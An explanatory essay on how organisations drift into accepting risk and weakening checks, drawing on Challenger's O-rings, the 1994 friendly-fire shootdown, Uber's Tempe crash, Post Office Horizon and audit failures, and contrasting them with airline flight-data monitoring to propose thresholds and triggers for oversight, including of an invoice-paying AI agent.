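The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. The table, based on the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, shows what happened when gas did reach them.

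| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why flights continued | What became acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the protective putty, and nobody raised the damage at the next flight's top-level review | Flying before anyone had solved the problem |
| February 1984 | Damage to first rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that damage could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing | Some damage on any flight |
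| January 1985 | Gas had passed several first rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | The exposure was brief and there was a backup | Gas getting past a first ring |
| April 1985 | One first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Engineers blamed a leak test at too low a pressure | Flying under a formal constraint that a manager waived each time |

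The same steps recur in each row. Engineers found damage and worked out why it was tolerable. The next shuttle came home safely, and the engineers came to expect the damage. At the next review they compared any new damage with what they had already accepted, although the original design allowed no damage.

The ring from April 1985 had lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol's calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal, but this one hadn't. Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to NASA's managers that this should have made them doubt the calculation for the other joints too.

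The backup was also less reliable than the reviews implied. In December 1982, NASA's booster managers formally recognised that the second ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. The following March, NASA waived its own rule requiring a backup, less than a week before the next launch. Two years later, the top-level review still gave the backup as a reason to accept damage.

In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which required each flight review to address the problem that had prompted it. He then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The managers above him apparently didn't know the constraint existed.

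One of the checks caused damage. Before launch, engineers tested the rings by pumping air between them, and at higher pressures this blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose in two steps, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers knew of the link but wanted the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a leak.

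### Why the reviews approved it

Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that the decisions made sense to the people who took them. Some signals were mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one. After damage in August 1984, for example, the next two flights had none. Other signals were weak, because engineers thought the circumstances too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it looked like normal operation.

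Schedule pressure added to this. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following the review procedure also convinced staff that they had done everything possible for safety. An auditor who checked only whether the reviews had taken place would have found little wrong.

The people overseeing the project depended on its engineers for their information, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the organisation they oversaw for funding and couldn't run their own tests. An outside panel was more independent but inspected infrequently. The Presidential Commission was surprised that no witness mentioned the safety staff in hours of testimony. Nobody had invited the safety staff to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

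Vaughan and the Presidential Commission disagree about how much people knew. The Commission found that those who decided to launch didn't know about the rings' recent problems and would probably have waited if they had known all the facts. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history but didn't see it as a threat. Some testimony supports the Commission, since the chief of the astronaut office called the rings "the secret seal". Both could be partly right if people knew that rings got damaged but not how serious the latest damage was.

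The difference matters for prevention. If leaders lack information, as OpenAI's leaders apparently did after the first alert in June 2026, staff need to tell them more. But if everyone already believes the problem is harmless, staff will only repeat that belief in further reports, and the organisation needs someone outside the project to test whether it is true.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept that as well. Vaughan finds almost the same organisational causes for both losses. However, she worked on the staff of the Columbia inquiry, which compared its findings with her earlier research, so the parallel doesn't independently confirm her theory.

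### When practice drifts away from the rules

At NASA, formal reviews approved the risk, but an organisation can also stop following its procedures without anyone approving the change. In his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, called this "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure.

Snook studied the April 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Under the written rules, fighters had to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopter crews had got into the habit of entering first when their missions required it. They were also using a different radio frequency and identification code from the ones the fighter pilots expected. The pilots assumed that no friendly aircraft could be ahead of them and mistook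 the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

Written procedures often prepare for rare occasions when several groups depend on one another. On most days the groups work independently, so each finds a quicker routine, and every safe day seems to confirm that the routine is fine. The routines become dangerous when the groups have to rely on one another and each assumes that the others are following the written procedure. *The Field Guide* (Dekker, 2017) likewise describes a drift into failure through repeated acts that seem harmless.

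The invoice company could drift in this way. Suppose its rules require the accounts team to phone a supplier before the agent pays into a changed account. The team stops phoning on busy days because it relies on the clerk's spot checks, and the clerk stops looking at bank details because she thinks the team phones. The check has lapsed without anyone deciding to drop it. A manager would find nothing wrong in the written procedure, but could discover the problem in an hour by comparing ten changed accounts with the phone records.

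### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both the crash and the company's supervision of its safety drivers, the employees who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how safety came to depend so heavily on one person's attention.

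Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It said that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Neither reason showed that a driver alone would stay alert. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

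Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber's system waited one second before responding to an emergency that needed hard braking, and relied on the driver to act. When Volvo simulated the crash, its braking system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

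The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

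A camera inside the car filmed all of this. Uber told investigators that managers spot-checked such videos at random, but it couldn't say how often, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. It also said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of possible misconduct. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash. She had travelled the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

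Moving to one driver probably weakened the spot checks too. Uber encouraged its drivers to report one another, and it usually checked a driver only after a report. After the change, no colleague was in the passenger seat to see the phone.

Uber's managers rarely reviewed videos, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It couldn't estimate how common phone use was because it didn't know how many checks managers had made. Even so, 18 cases should have been reason enough to check more often.

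A very small random sample would have been enough to catch behaviour this common. If a manager had checked ten random moments of video from the driver's last trip, there would have been a 98% chance of seeing the driver looking down in at least one. Drivers sometimes had to look down at the tablet, so the manager would then have needed to watch a little more of the video. Nobody has established whether the driver's earlier trips were similar.

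The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It listed Uber's ineffective oversight, poor risk assessment and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency explains why attention fades, but streaming a show for a whole trip seems more deliberate. Regular video checks would have addressed both fading attention and deliberate distraction.

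Uber later went back to two people per car. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

### Post Office Horizon

The Post Office investigated people intensively because it trusted a computer system. From 1999, British post offices kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu ran. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters and others in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself.

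A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times.

Fujitsu kept a detailed record of each branch's transactions, called audit data, which was much better evidence than the summaries the Post Office normally used. But investigators had to request it, and the contract covered only a limited number of requests a year. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose evidence about it. In many of the cases, the Post Office had not obtained the audit data.

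Even the audit data could mislead. Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, and in the early version of Horizon some of their entries would look as if the subpostmaster had made them. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. A subpostmaster who said they had not made an entry could have been telling the truth even if the record appeared to prove otherwise.

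The law made Horizon harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer had worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The presumption saves time when nobody has a real reason to doubt a machine. But subpostmasters needed technical records to challenge Horizon, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled those records.

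Because investigators trusted Horizon, they responded to a shortfall by searching the branch and the subpostmaster's finances for the missing money, and had little reason to request logs that might reveal a bug. Many subpostmasters paid or pleaded guilty, and each of those cases could then look like further evidence that Horizon was right. Subpostmasters' complaints should have worked as fire alarms, but they became evidence against the people who made them, many of whom recall being told that nobody else had a problem.

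In July 2025, the first volume of the public inquiry's report concluded that some senior staff had known, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. Gradual drift therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. Better internal measurement offers little protection if the people who receive the results conceal them, so the person accused also needs access to the data.

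### Audits that give false comfort

Outside audits, which should catch an organisation that has stopped checking, can also fail. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, note that organisations rely heavily on safety audits but researchers have rarely studied how well they work. Hutchinson and colleagues used counterfactual logic, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, to analyse what accident investigators mean when they blame poor auditing. For example, an investigator might write that auditors would have found a fault if they had inspected the equipment as well as the paperwork.

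Accident inquiries can show what investigators think was missing from an audit, but they can't show how often audits fail, because they follow accidents and so leave out audits that prevented one.

An explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers in 1998. About six months earlier, a team from Esso's parent company had audited its safety management system and judged that it was working well. The team had not highlighted that a planned study of the plant's hazards had never taken place.

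Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* uses "probative blindness" for safety work that provides assurance the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a site is safe, and an audit passes 95% of safe sites. If it also passes 95% of unsafe sites, a pass should leave the manager's confidence at 90%. If it passes half of the unsafe sites, a pass should raise that confidence to about 94%. A manager who doesn't know how often the audit passes unsafe sites can't tell how much more confident a pass should make them.

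### How airlines keep checking what they trust

Many airlines analyse the data from almost every flight, even though they trust their pilots and aircraft a great deal. In flight-data monitoring, a recorder stores measurements such as speed, height and engine power. After landing, software compares these with the airline's limits and flags events such as a fast approach or a steep descent that exceeded them. Analysts review the flagged flights and look for trends. International standards have required such programmes for large airliners since 2005.

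The programmes normally don't use the data to punish pilots for honest mistakes, and airlines limit who can identify the crew. These protections remove some of the deterrence that made the field audits effective, but they give pilots less reason to resist the monitoring and more reason to explain what happened.

Flight data can reveal drift before it causes an accident. If the share of steep approaches at one airport rises from 2% to 5% over a few months, an analyst can see the change even if every plane landed safely. NASA also measured its O-rings after flights, but it changed its definition of normal to fit the measurements. An airline that raised its limits each time crews exceeded them would have the same problem.

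Recorded data is useful only if someone looks at it. In 2014, a business jet crashed in Bedford, Massachusetts, killing seven people, after its pilots tried to take off with the flight controls locked. Investigators found from the jet's recorder that the pilots had skipped full checks of the controls before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. Routine analysis of the data could have revealed the habit months earlier.

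Flight-data monitoring is only part of the reason airlines are safe, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved as well. Like the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, it works best for faults that software can be programmed in advance to detect.

### What inquiries into failures can't prove

Nobody holds a public inquiry into a company that reduced its checks and had no accident. Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies reduce their checks and 200 don't, and 1% of each group has an accident. Investigators would find that eight of the ten companies with accidents had reduced their checks, even though doing so made no difference to the risk. To know whether the reductions were dangerous, they would also need to study the 990 companies without accidents.

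Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer. Dekker (2002) argues that investigators should reconstruct why people's actions made sense at the time instead of judging them by what everyone knows now. Vaughan notes that the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission. A rule that stopped all flights after any anomaly would have grounded it permanently.

But some of the evidence against launching Challenger was available in advance. The record of safe flights was short and came from warmer conditions. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. The joints had been at 53°F on the coldest of those launches, and they were at 31°F on Challenger's last. In a Thiokol test reported in June 1985, a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact with the metal after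 ten minutes.

Reducing checks on a system with a good record can still be right, and isn't in itself a sign of drift. The Claude Code users who approve more actions automatically may be responding sensibly to a better product.

### Telling earned trust from drift

When an organisation reduces its checks, these cases suggest looking for a threshold it set in advance, a measurement that continues after the reduction, and a trigger that brings the checks back.

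| Case | Threshold set in advance | Continuing measurement | Trigger that restores scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's O-rings | The design allowed no damage, but managers kept accepting more | Inspection of recovered boosters | A launch constraint, which one manager could waive |
| Uber's move to one driver | No standard for a lone driver's attention in the reasons Uber gave | Video of every trip, which managers rarely watched | Mainly reports from colleagues, who were no longer in the car |
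| Post Office Horizon | The Post Office presumed that the system was reliable | Audit data, which investigators often didn't request | Complaints, which the Post Office often held against the subpostmaster |
| Airline flight-data monitoring | Limits on speed, descent and other measurements | Automated analysis of nearly every flight | Review of flights that exceed a limit |

Of the three organisations, NASA came closest to having everything it needed. It had a clear original standard, careful measurements and a formal way to stop flights. But Mulloy was responsible both for imposing the launch constraint and for getting the boosters ready to fly, and he could waive the constraint repeatedly. A trigger therefore also needs an owner who doesn't benefit from ignoring it.

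The invoice company could write its rule before it reduces any checks. For example, once the clerk has made 3,000 clean checks and caught at least 80% of the planted faults, the company would cut her random checks from 100 a day to 40 but keep planting faults. It would go back to 100 the next day if the agent paid a wrong account, the company changed the model, or the clerk's detection rate fell below 70%. Only the finance director could waive this, in writing, and a second waiver in a row would go to the board.
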